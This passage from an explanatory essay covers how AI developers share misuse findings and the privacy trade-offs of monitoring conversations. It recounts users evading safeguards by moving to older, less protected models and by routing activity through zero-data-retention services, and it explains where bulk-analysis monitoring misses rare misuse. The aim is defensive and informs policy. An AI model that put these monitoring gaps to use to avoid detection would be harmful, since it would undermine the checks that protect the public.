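### How findings reach later models and other companies

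Investigations can change what a developer tests and protects against. In the study of 832 banned accounts, Anthropic found that the most dangerous users stood out for how they organized AI agents to work together, and no longer for their technical skill. It then updated its classifiers to detect the highest-risk attackers and extended its probes to cover their typical behavior. The finding also means that a threat model may need revision if it assumes a novice will cause less damage than an expert.

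Anthropic's September report also covers misuse involving conventional weapons for the first time, in six cases. The company introduced classifiers for high-yield explosives and weapons development. In response to the misuse, its red team built new tests of whether models can help locate people or engineer drones that strike moving targets, so evaluations of later models will also cover conventional weapons.

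Developers also need to watch for misuse of their older models. A researcher working on highly dangerous forms of bird flu spent weeks using Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5 because the classifiers on stronger models blocked requests on the subject. Anthropic judges that the weaker models gave mostly clerical help. The case is good evidence that the newer safeguards worked, but it also shows that users will look for the least protected model a company still offers.

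Sharing findings matters because attackers use several companies' products. When Anthropic closed the virologists' platform in May, it passed its findings to the affected AI developers and to government authorities. It also shared findings with other developers when it found weapons projects on their services. A company that receives network addresses or account details can search its own records for them, and it can use a description of the behavior to improve its classifiers.

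Companies can also share their detection tools. In November 2026, OpenAI released a tool for finding child sexual abuse material, along with guidance for other developers and support for police investigators. *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse* describes coordination among organizations as essential to this work. Child sexual abuse is one of the easier areas for cooperation because almost no legitimate use resembles the abuse.

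Biological cases are harder to describe publicly. Anthropic withheld the research institutions, countries and techniques in its biological cases, and in most of them the organism too. The people involved were working scientists, and the company did not claim that they intended harm, so naming them could have hurt innocent people. Detailed descriptions might also have taught others how to avoid detection. A developer can tell a government or another company more than it tells the public, but the accused person may be unable to challenge a private accusation. The recipient should therefore investigate for itself before it closes an account.

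Laws now require large developers to report some serious incidents to authorities within fixed deadlines, but these rules don't ensure that a competitor hears about a new method of misuse in time to stop it.

### The conflict with privacy

Account-level monitoring depends on stored conversations, which may contain medical questions, business secrets or confessions. Keeping them longer helps a developer find more patterns, but it also increases how much a thief or a government could obtain. If the developer deletes everything after 30 days, it can't recognize a project that someone spread over three months. A compromise is to delete most conversations quickly and keep flagged ones for longer, but the early stages of a task split across conversations may never raise a flag.

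Human review intrudes further on privacy, because a person has to read an alarming conversation to recognize that it is part of a novel. Developers can have a model summarize the suspicious parts first so that fewer people read private material. They can also restrict reviewers to their assigned cases and log everything the reviewers open. A mistake is more serious when the company refers someone to the police, which is one reason to publish how many referrals proved justified.

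Some business customers buy a service with zero data retention, which means the developer doesn't keep their requests and answers. A hospital or law firm may have a good reason to want this. The virologists' platform used such a service to hide what its customers were doing, and after the bans those customers still reached Claude through partners that offered zero data retention. Anthropic could probably investigate as much as it did only because the platform's developers also used Claude through other accounts.

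A developer could still screen these customers' requests as they arrive and keep only the scores. It would then know that an account had triggered 40 biology alerts in a week, but not whether the user was planning an attack or a vaccine trial. The developer could also require the business to monitor its own users and investigate when alerts rise. This would fail with a business set up to avoid safeguards, so developers need to check who is buying the service before they agree not to keep the requests.

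Developers can also study use in bulk. A model summarizes each conversation and leaves out identifying details, software groups similar summaries, and staff see only descriptions of groups above a minimum size. Anthropic's Clio, introduced in 2024, works broadly this way. Staff can use it to learn that a new kind of fraud is spreading without reading anyone's messages.

The minimum group size that protects individuals also hides rare misuse. If staff see only groups of at least 100 accounts, a weapons project run from nine accounts won't appear. Lowering the minimum would make the project easier to find, but would also make it easier to identify a person with an unusual illness from a summary. Once staff open the conversations behind a suspicious group, everyone in that group loses the protection, including users the software placed there by mistake.
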